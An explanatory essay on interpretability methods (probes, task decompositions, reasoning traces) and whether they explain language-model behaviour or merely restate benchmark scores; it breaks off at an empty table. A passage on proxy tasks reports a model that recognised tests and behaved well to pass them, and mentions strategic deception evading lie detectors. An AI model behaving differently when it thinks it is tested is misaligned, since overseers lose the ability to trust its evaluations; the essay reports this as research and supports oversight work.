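# Do probes, task decompositions and reasoning traces explain model behaviour or restate benchmarks?

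## What are probes, task decompositions and reasoning traces meant to explain?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on huge collections of writing, which produces a network of billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. They choose the training method but don't specify what the model learns, so when it gets a question wrong, they can't look up the reason in a design document. Researchers mostly try to find the reason afterwards in one of three ways. Some use small classifiers, called probes, to read information out of the model's internals. Some use a task decomposition, which splits a task into component skills, and measure each skill separately. Others take the model's reasoning trace, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, as the explanation for that answer.

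With all three methods, a researcher can mistake a description of the task or the scores for an explanation of the model.

### From text to an answer

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard picture. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block transforms the numbers at each position separately, and both blocks add their output to what was already there. For layer *l*:

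x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(l) + feedforward(l)

Here x(l) denotes the numbers that enter the layer. All the values the network computes while processing an input are called activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. If the text is "The capital of Spain is", the token "Madrid" should score highest. The model adds a high-scoring token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete.

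Because every block adds to a running sum, a researcher can estimate how much a given block contributed to the score for "Madrid". The researcher can also overwrite some activations, run the rest of the network as usual and see whether the answer changes. A deliberate change to the internals or the input is called an intervention. People who study brains have nothing like this access, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

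Most public knowledge of what models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each question is called an item, and a model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, separates two quantities this score can represent, accuracy on the benchmark's own items and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly on the first but not on the second, because an estimate of the second has to allow for which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

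### What the three accounts look like

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to study prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which a model should complete with something like "mammal". The researchers ran prompts of this form through open models with and without the "not", and recorded the activations at the last token of the negated phrase (here "amphibian"). They then trained a classifier, the probe, to tell the two versions apart. By the fourth layer it was almost always right, so the activations at "amphibian" carry the information that a "not" came before it. This result doesn't show whether the model uses that information, or how much of the classifier's success comes from the classifier's own training.

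A word problem illustrates task decomposition. Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes; how much does she earn? In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) split such problems into formulation, which is writing the expression 12 × (50/60), and arithmetic, which is calculating its value, 10. They tested each part alone, by asking for the expression without the result or by supplying the expression and asking for the result. When models had to answer without writing out steps, they made fewer errors in formulation than in arithmetic. Letting four of the models write out steps raised their accuracy by an average of 59 percentage points on arithmetic, but only 7 points on formulation with letters in place of the numbers. Someone who saw only the wrong final answers might have concluded that the models could not reason about the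 problems, when on many items they could not do the arithmetic.

A reasoning trace for the same problem might read, "Fifty minutes is five sixths of an hour, and five sixths of 12 is 10." The model produces this trace by the same process as all its other text, and the trace may not describe how the model got to 10. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind those decisions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both written rationales and simple probes as useful clues, but not as mechanistic explanations by themselves.

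### Three things to explain

Someone who asks "Why did the model get that wrong?" may want to know what makes the item harder than other items, what happened inside the model between the prompt and the answer, or why another model got the item right when this one didn't. People switch between these questions without noticing, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

Item difficulty is the easiest to study because it requires only scores. NIST fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models to estimate each question's difficulty separately from each language model's capability. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was harder than physics or biology, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were difficult for the models. These results describe the questions, but they do not explain how any of the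 22 models arrives at an answer in chemistry. They also do not explain why one model outscores another, since a question that is equally hard for every model cannot account for differences in their scores.

Which problems are harder for a system is sometimes a clue to how it solves them. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, the philosopher Cummins imagines two machines that multiply. One uses the method of partial products that children learn at school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. Both give correct products, so a test of accuracy cannot separate them. But the second takes twice as long over 24 × N as over 12 × N and the first does not, so timing reveals which procedure each one uses. Cummins then adds a third machine, which calculates how long repeated addition would have taken and delays its answers to match. Its timing would mislead an investigator, who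 would have to disable part of the machine or try very large numbers to find out how it works. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations.

Cheng and colleagues had shown that models can write the expression for a problem when asked for it alone, but this did not show that a model forms anything like an expression when it answers directly. To find out, they took activations from one problem and put them into another. In their illustration, a model working on 5 + 3 receives the activations from a subtraction problem stated in letters, and its answer changes from 8 to 2. This is evidence about how the model reaches its answer on simple problems of one or two steps. Measuring accuracy on more problems could not have provided it.

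Patterns found by comparing models may not hold within any one model, a problem psychologists know well from comparing people. Borsboom (2009) points out in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* that if genes account for 80% of the differences in height in a population, it does not follow that a person two metres tall owes 1.60 m to genes and the rest to the environment. The 80% describes variation across people, which a single person does not have. A relationship within each person can even be the reverse of the one across people. Coffee might make every drinker more neurotic even though heavy coffee drinkers are, on the whole, less neurotic than light ones. Likewise, every model in a group might do better when its reasoning trace is longer, even though the models with the longest traces are the weakest in the group.

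Explanations that appeal to ability have the same problem. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden consider the claim that Einstein would have failed an intelligence test if he had had the intelligence of a fruit fly. In their view, this claim only compares humans with fruit flies and contains no information about the structure of Einstein's intellect. Their more formal reason is that a cause has to vary with its effect, but in a standard measurement model one person's level of intelligence is constant. "Model A beat model B because it has more reasoning ability" may therefore be a fair summary of a difference between A and B without explaining how A answered any single question.

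Explaining a model's behaviour also doesn't necessarily explain how it ranks against other models. If researchers found the exact mechanism by which a model handles the word "not", and every other model had the same mechanism working equally well, the finding would explain how each model handles the word but not why some models rank above others.

### A model that is bad at negation

Suppose a model answers 95% of plain questions correctly and 60% of questions that contain a negation, and someone explains the gap by saying that the model has a weak ability to handle negation. This is true as a remark about the items, since the negated ones are harder for this model. But it doesn't explain how the model works unless it adds something that the two scores don't already contain. Molière mocked doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a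 power to cause sleep, and Cummins uses the joke against psychological laws that repeat a phenomenon in more general terms. Such an account is a restatement, meaning that it adds nothing about the model beyond the structure of the task and the observed scores.

Restatements can look much more technical than that. Suppose that the questions have yes-or-no answers, so that a "not" reverses the correct answer. A model that overlooked every "not" would get about 5% of the negated questions right, namely the ones whose plain versions it gets wrong. Perhaps, then, the imagined model overlooks "not" in some fraction *f* of cases:

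0.95 × (1 − f) + 0.05 × f = 0.60

This gives f ≈ 0.39. The 39% is calculated from the two scores and an assumption about the task, so "the model overlooks 39% of negations" restates the gap between the scores in different units, even though it sounds like a description of a mechanism.

The claim becomes useful when someone applies it to new inputs, such as questions with two negations that cancel out. If the model overlooks each "not" independently, it will overlook exactly one of the two about 48% of the time, and its accuracy will fall to roughly 52%. If instead certain questions lead it to overlook every "not" they contain, it will either catch both or miss both. Either way it will arrive at the correct meaning, so accuracy will stay at 95%. Both versions fit the original scores perfectly, but their predictions for the new questions differ by 43 points. "A weak ability to handle negation"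 is compatible with both outcomes, so it can't be used to predict either.

Real models show a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, pairs of candidate answers. It scored the correct one higher on 95.2% of plain prompts but only 50.5% of negated ones, about what guessing would produce. Yet in 97.4% of the pairs the "not" did shift the scores in the right direction, often by too little to change which answer came out on top. When the researchers cut off the later attention blocks from most of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%. They tried every layer as the starting point and reported the best, so the gain is somewhat overstated, but accuracy rose by between 8 and 21 points in all six models they tested. At least part of the failure therefore came from later layers overriding an ability the models had, and describing it as weak ability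 would have pointed researchers towards the wrong repair.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found the problem in recent commercial models as well, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They negated questions that a model had answered correctly, for example by asking for a city that is not the capital of Spain. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the responses repeated the old answer, in this example "Madrid". Repeats were more common when the model's confidence in the original answer had been higher. This pattern could not have been inferred from the two scores, and the opposite would have been a reasonable guess, since higher confidence in the correct answer should make it easier to rule out.

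The two groups do not fully agree on the mechanism. Zhou and colleagues think that models mainly construct a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". Yoon and colleagues describe a model that weakens its retrieval of the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative, without using the original answer to work out what to exclude. The groups used different prompts, and each may be right about its own, but further experiments could settle the disagreement.

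Yoon and colleagues also used their diagnosis to design a repair. They trained Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, to shift its preferences further the more confident it had been of the original answer. They trained on one benchmark, and on five others the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Ordinary training on example answers raised the share slightly more, to 86.5%, but it taught the model to avoid "Madrid" by giving nearly everyone the same stock answer. On the benchmark used for training, the most common reply within each category of answer grew from about 9% of replies to about 92%.

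## What separates an explanation of a model from a description of its task?

Molière's doctors were not completely wrong about opium. By giving it a "dormitive virtue", they at least ruled out that their patients fell asleep because the room was dark. But the same answer would do for any other sleeping drug, it points to no ingredient that a chemist could take out, and nobody could use it to work out what opium will do in a new case. Accounts of language models can fall short in the same ways. Five tests catch most of these failures:

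1. Contrast: would the account read the same for an untrained network, or for a system that solves the task differently?
2. Intervention: does changing the part that the account names change the behaviour as stated, and leave other behaviour alone?
3. New prediction: on data that nobody used to form the account, does it beat the task baseline, meaning the best prediction from task features and the model's overall score alone?
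4. Rivals: has anyone excluded the other accounts that fit the same data?
5. Match: does the evidence concern the same thing as the claim?

### An account to test

The model imagined earlier answered 95% of plain yes-or-no questions correctly and 60% of negated ones. Suppose a researcher wants to go further than "it overlooks 39% of negations" and proposes a mechanism. A small group of components in the middle layers, which she calls the flipper, switches on when a question contains a "not" and reverses the answer the model would otherwise give. It switches on for 61% of negated questions. On the rest it stays off, and the model answers as though the "not" were absent. This gives the right score of 60%, but it had to, because she chose the 61% to fit. (The flipper and all its numbers are imaginary.)

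Her account is what Cummins calls a functional analysis, which explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities and showing how they fit together. Cummins thinks such an analysis is worth more when the parts are much simpler than the whole and different in kind from it. "A weak ability to handle negation" fails because its only part is the capacity it is meant to explain. The flipper does better, but so would steps written by a teacher who had never seen a language model: notice the "not", answer the plain question, reverse the answer. A functional analysis can therefore break the question down correctly and still be wrong about how the model answers it.

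### Would another system get the same account?

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information. The computational level is what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is how physical parts carry out those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this scheme to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They point out that researchers already know essentially everything about the implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications with known numbers. Researchers can also easily get a computational description, since it is the same for every system that does the task, including both of Cummins's multiplying machines, but they lack an algorithmic one.

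For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an account can fit a model. An account has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if it also gives intermediate values, layer by layer, that closely match the model's activations. The teacher's list might match the model's outputs well, but it contains no intermediate values to compare with the activations.

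The simplest comparison is with an untrained network, whose weights are random. It can't handle negation, so a method that finds a negation mechanism in it must be picking up something else. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that automatically written descriptions of a network's features can score highly even on random structure. They attribute this to testing many hypotheses at once, and cite a brain-imaging study in which Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The scans showed apparent brain activity, which disappeared once the researchers corrected for the thousands of comparisons they had made.

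Suppose a researcher searches a model for components that respond to negation, and those she finds separate negated from plain questions 97% of the time. If the same search on an untrained copy of the model reaches only 55%, her explanation passes the test. If it reaches 94%, the original score mostly reflects the wording of her questions, half of which contain the word "not".

An untrained network is a weak baseline, though. Comparing the model with a trained system that handles negation differently, perhaps by looking up opposites, would be more informative, but such systems are hard to find and the researcher needs independent knowledge of how they work. An account that fits two systems is not always flawed, since they may share a mechanism.

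### Does changing the part change the behaviour?

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that, roughly, X causes Y if someone could change Y by changing X and nothing else that bears on Y. On his account, an explanation is good to the extent that it lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Carl Craver, who writes about neuroscience, adds that a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and producing the behaviour also changes what the part does.

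Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information. It must also be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property, so that the model treats an input as having the property when it doesn't.

These conditions lead to exact predictions about the flipper. If the researcher forces it off, the model should answer every negated question as though it were plain, so accuracy on those questions should drop from 60% to 5%, while accuracy on plain questions stays at 95%. If she forces it on, accuracy on negated questions should rise to 95%, and accuracy on plain questions should fall from 95% to 5% because the model reverses answers it would have got right. The account fails if forcing the flipper off brings accuracy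 on both kinds of question to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, because that result would show only that the intervention broke the model.

Even clean results can mislead. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026, a separate paper with the same short title) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on a known feature. Changing the activations along the direction thought to stand for the feature altered the behaviour as expected, but so did changing them along a direction at right angles to it. The effect therefore could not show that the first direction was the one that mattered. The opposite error is also possible, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls self-repair. Removing a part that normally matters may then change very little.

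### Does the account predict anything new?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophers Kuhn and Lakatos to separate two kinds of success. For an account E, they define:

accuracy = P(data used to form E | E)

fruitfulness = P(data not available when E was formed | E)

The 60% score doesn't count towards the flipper account's fruitfulness, because the researcher chose the 61% to match it. More data of the same kind is also a weaker test of an account than data a critic collected to break it.

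They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. Formally, an account is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase this quantity, where k is a measure of complexity:

log(accuracy) − k(E)

If the flipper account fails on long questions and the researcher adds "except on long questions", the exception raises both accuracy and k. If she can easily add an exception for any bad result, the account did not rule out much.

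The researcher's prediction also has to beat one made without looking inside the model. Suppose most models struggle when a question is long and the "not" comes early. Someone who knows this and the model's overall score might correctly forecast, for 70% of new negated questions, whether the model will answer correctly. The researcher instead checks whether the flipper is on, and forecasts a right answer if it is and a wrong one if it isn't. If her account is correct, 95% of her forecasts will be too. If only 71% are, she has learned almost nothing from the flipper's activity that she could not have learned from the questions.

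Accurate predictions of a model's output don't by themselves establish the mechanism that produced it. The activations just before the output determine the answer, so someone could use them to predict it almost perfectly without knowing how the model reached it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to an oracle's prophecies, which people may reasonably believe because of the oracle's record without learning why they come true.

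### Do other accounts fit equally well?

Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to argue that the field needs agreed criteria for choosing between explanations, because without them researchers rely on taste.

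Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them immediately. Similarly, which rival accounts of a model a researcher can rule out depends on what she can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues call the accounts that her methods can't tell apart an equivalence class, and she can conclude only that the correct account is in that class.

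There is a simple alternative to the flipper account. The components may just push the model to answer "no" whenever a question contains "not", without reversing anything. If "no" is the correct answer to 60% of the negated questions, this model also scores 60%. It also behaves like the flipper when the researcher forces the components off, answering the plain question and scoring 5%. She can distinguish the two accounts by sorting the negated questions by their correct answer. The flipper account passes if the model scores around 60% in both groups, and fails if it scores 98% where the correct answer is "no" and 3% where it is "yes".

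Researchers don't often state the assumptions their evidence needs to single out one mechanism. Of ten papers Lin and Liu checked, six discussed these assumptions in part, and none had a section on them. Eight at least partly treated good scores on a validation measure as support for a causal claim. Two people then coded 30 papers for Lin and Liu and also found no dedicated section, but they saw little more than titles and abstracts, which would be unlikely to reveal one. The smaller audit is better evidence, although Lin and Liu chose its papers by hand and only one person coded them. Their point that "Validation is not identification" holds regardless of the exact numbers.

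No researcher can list every possible rival, so passing this test only ever means that the account has beaten the ones somebody thought of.

### Is the evidence about the same thing as the claim?

Joshi and colleagues compare claims with evidence using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

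Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, she may say that the intervention works under the conditions she tried. She may not yet call what she found *the* refusal mechanism, or expect it to stop new kinds of attack. They collect similar mismatches between evidence and claim in a table, and several of these correspond to one of the other tests.

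| What people conclude | What the evidence shows | Test that would expose the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model computes with a concept | A probe can read the concept from the activations | Intervention |
| This is the circuit for the behaviour | One circuit produces matching output, and others might too | Rivals |
| The behaviour depends on this component | Changing the component is enough to change the behaviour | Intervention, by removing the component |
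| The mechanism works in general | It works on the prompts tested | New prediction |
| One direction in the activations encodes the concept | It is the single most predictive direction for that dataset | Rivals |

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the method supports. That estimate depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

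Every question used to test the flipper so far contained the word "not". If the researcher wants to claim a mechanism for negation, she also has to test "never", "nobody" and "without". Suppose the model scores 60% on those as well. If forcing the flipper off lowers that score to 6%, her claim stands. If the score stays at 60%, she has found a mechanism only for "not" and should limit her claim to that word.

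A claim about why one model beats another needs another kind of evidence. Imagine a second model that scores 80% on negated questions. If the flipper explains the difference, it should switch on for about 83% of those questions in the second model, because 0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.05 ≈ 0.80. If it switches on for only 61%, as in the first model, the difference comes from something else. It may even come from outside the network that contains the flipper because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, capability evaluations usually score a whole system, including the prompting strategy and any tools.

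A claim can pass this test just by being modest. For example, the claim that one can read the presence of a "not" from layer 4 may match its evidence perfectly and still explain very little.

### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers who developed these methods now doubt that complete explanations are the right goal. Nanda and colleagues report that their interpretability team at Google DeepMind has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team measures progress with proxy tasks. These are objective tasks on current models that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly yet, such as evaluating future models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

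Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass. An interpretability team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations connected with this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the team's understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete.

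DeepMind had less success with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and judged them largely by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals, but Nanda and colleagues now think this taught them little. They learned more by testing their prediction that classifiers built on the features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which mostly turned out to be false. This amounts to the new-prediction test. They also say that a proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis about the model, so they disagree less with people who want explanations than it first appears.

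Anthropic's team has made a similar move. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift away from fully understanding networks towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved. Those investigations often depend on what drove a model's decision, so they still require an explanation, though not a complete one.

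This attitude also has philosophical grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it, and that a rough one may be enough for steering a model but not for guaranteeing its behaviour. They also think mechanistic interpretability relies on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. Cammarata is more optimistic, proposing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. In image models with newer architectures, Cammarata found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, against almost none in an older model. Researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network uses it, but if Cammarata is right, DeepMind's team may have lowered its ambitions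 too early.

In reply to the pragmatic view, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever produced it generalises beyond that task. Two different internal mechanisms could do equally well on the proxy while only one does well on the real goal, so success on the proxy doesn't show which one the model has. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. Nanda and colleagues also recognise the danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes "I should lie now". Such a detector would score very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

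If a tool works on a model, that is still a good reason to use it on that model. But even the Sonnet result needs some of the same tests before anyone can interpret it. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty of such work is verifying that the behaviour involved awareness of being tested and that the change wasn't a side effect of the intervention. If subtracting a random direction of the same size also raised the rate to 8%, Anthropic would have learned that tampering makes the model misbehave, but little about what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

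## What does a probe's accuracy measure?

The negation probe described earlier was almost always right by the fourth layer. That score depends on the model, the kind of classifier, the labels and the test sentences. Since about 2019, researchers have developed several controls to work out how much of a probe's score is due to the model.

### How a researcher trains a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. She freezes the model, so that nothing she does afterwards changes it. She runs a few thousand sentences through it and, for each noun and verb, saves the activations from one layer as a list of numbers, h. She gives each list a label, 1 for a noun and 0 for a verb, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies every number in h by a weight, adds up the results and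 converts the total into a probability:

P(noun) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Finally, she tests the probe on sentences she kept out of its training, and its accuracy is the share of words it labels correctly. Some researchers prefer larger probes, which are small neural networks, because a weighted sum may miss a property that the activations encode in a more complicated form.

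The researcher takes the labels from a grammatical analysis of English, and the model never receives them. The labels therefore bring the structure of the task into the result. A probe that can only answer "noun" or "verb" will label every word as one or the other, even if the model groups words in some other way.

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov writes a probe's performance as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f is the model, D_O is the model's training data and D_P is the data used to train and test the probe. A claim such as "the model encodes parts of speech with 97% accuracy" leaves out the probe and its data, although changing either could change the number.

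Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* states the claim more carefully. The activations have features that predict the property on new examples better than some baseline, and a particular family of classifiers can find those features when trained in a particular way on particular data. The article compares careless readings of probes to saying that a camera has learned to recognise objects because someone can train a network to recognise them in its photographs.

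### Random labels

A large enough probe might memorise which words are nouns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily probes of ELMo, an early language model, could do this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

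| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate on nonsense tags. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on arbitrary ones. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, not that it did. Barez and colleagues interpret low selectivity the same way in their 2026 survey, where selectivity is still a standard check.

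Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do well on the first layer because it is closer to the input, where individual words are easier to identify.

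This comparison also exposes a weakness of control tasks. To memorise a random tag for each word, a probe must identify the word from the model's activations, so its accuracy on random tags depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone.

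A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations from a given point in a reasoning trace will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the trace succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes after shuffling the labels among activations from the same position. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). At the layers the paper concentrates on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

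### Measuring effort and information

Accuracy doesn't measure how hard it is to get the labels from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difficulty in bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and less than 0.02 bits when p is 0.99. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to get it to him.

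One way to count this cost is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on what Bob has received, use it to encode the next block, and retrain on the longer record. With K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first block and S blocks in total, the bill is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1), for i from 1 to S − 1

Here p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next block. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it from a few examples, and the labels in later blocks take few bits to encode.

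On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a large probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). Yet the random tags took 302 kilobits to send by this method, and the real ones 173. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had the shorter code with all ten.

They also applied the previous section's contrast test, comparing ELMo with a copy that kept its word representations but had random weights in every layer above. In the first of those layers, probes identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy in the trained network and 95.7% in the random one. Probes on the word representations alone reached 91.3%, so even randomly mixing in neighbouring words helps a probe. Training the upper layers added only about two points of accuracy, although it shortened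 the code from 294 to 192 kilobits.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the usual preference for simple probes. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that the activations R reduce uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The difference is the information the activations carry about the label. An imperfect probe can only underestimate this information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, regardless of its size.

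Their argument implies that the total amount of information about grammar in a model's activations doesn't show what the model has learned. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much. An untrained network could also meet that condition.

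Pimentel and colleagues therefore measure the gain over a control function c, which strips the activations down to the identity of the word:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They did this for BERT, a language model from Google, in 11 languages. For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave higher estimates than the word alone in only five of the languages. For grammatical relations, they were higher in all 11, but by at most 12%. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the word alone is a strong baseline, and a probe can score very well without using anything the model learned about context.

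The two approaches give opposite advice about the size of a probe because they measure different things. Pimentel and colleagues estimate how much information is present, and Voita and Titov estimate how easily a classifier can extract it. The second measure is more useful for explaining a model, since later layers also have to extract whatever information they use. But information that a probe can extract easily may not be easy for those layers to extract.

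### Information that the model did not need

A probe may easily extract a property that the model never needed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks on a control dataset in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They then trained probes to tell past from present. In the simplest network, which adds up the representations of the words in a sentence, the probe's accuracy was 82.2% when the network had trained on the control data and 82.4% when it had trained on the same amount of ordinary data. In the other three designs, the two accuracies differed by at most about two percentage points.

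Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest network from random representations instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. But including both tenses in the training data still made almost no difference to accuracy.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" that was irrelevant to the answer into a random half of the strings, and probes could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units kept less of this information. Modern language models are far larger and learn to predict text of every kind, so a probe will probably find many properties that don't affect a particular answer. To find out which ones the model uses, researchers have to intervene,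 for instance by erasing a property from the activations.

### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If probes measure knowledge that models rely on, we might expect models with higher probe scores to do better on tests of that knowledge. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, checked this for English grammar in 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters.

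They trained three linear probes to recover a sentence's parse tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. The structural probe learns a matrix B that makes distances between activations match the number of links between words in the tree:

number of links between words i and j ≈ ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

A procedure then links the words so that the total distance is as small as possible, and the probe's score is the share of these links that are correct. The orthogonal structural probe splits B into a rotation and a set of scaling factors. The head word probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it must also predict the direction of each link correctly.

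Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe to measure the general quality of a model's activations. The probe had to recover distances in meaning between words with the same part of speech, as measured by an older set of word representations that ignores context. This task shouldn't require any grammar.

The test of behaviour was BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 13 grammatical phenomena. In each pair only one sentence is grammatical, as with "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. With one data point per model, the researchers fitted two regressions:

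y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + ε

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

Here y is accuracy on BLiMP, x₁ is the score of a syntax probe, x₂ is the score of the control probe and ε is the error. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in y between models that the regression accounts for, and it can fall slightly below zero. The table gives results for single probes. The p-values for individual phenomena are corrected for 13 tests.

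| Probe | Part of BLiMP | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
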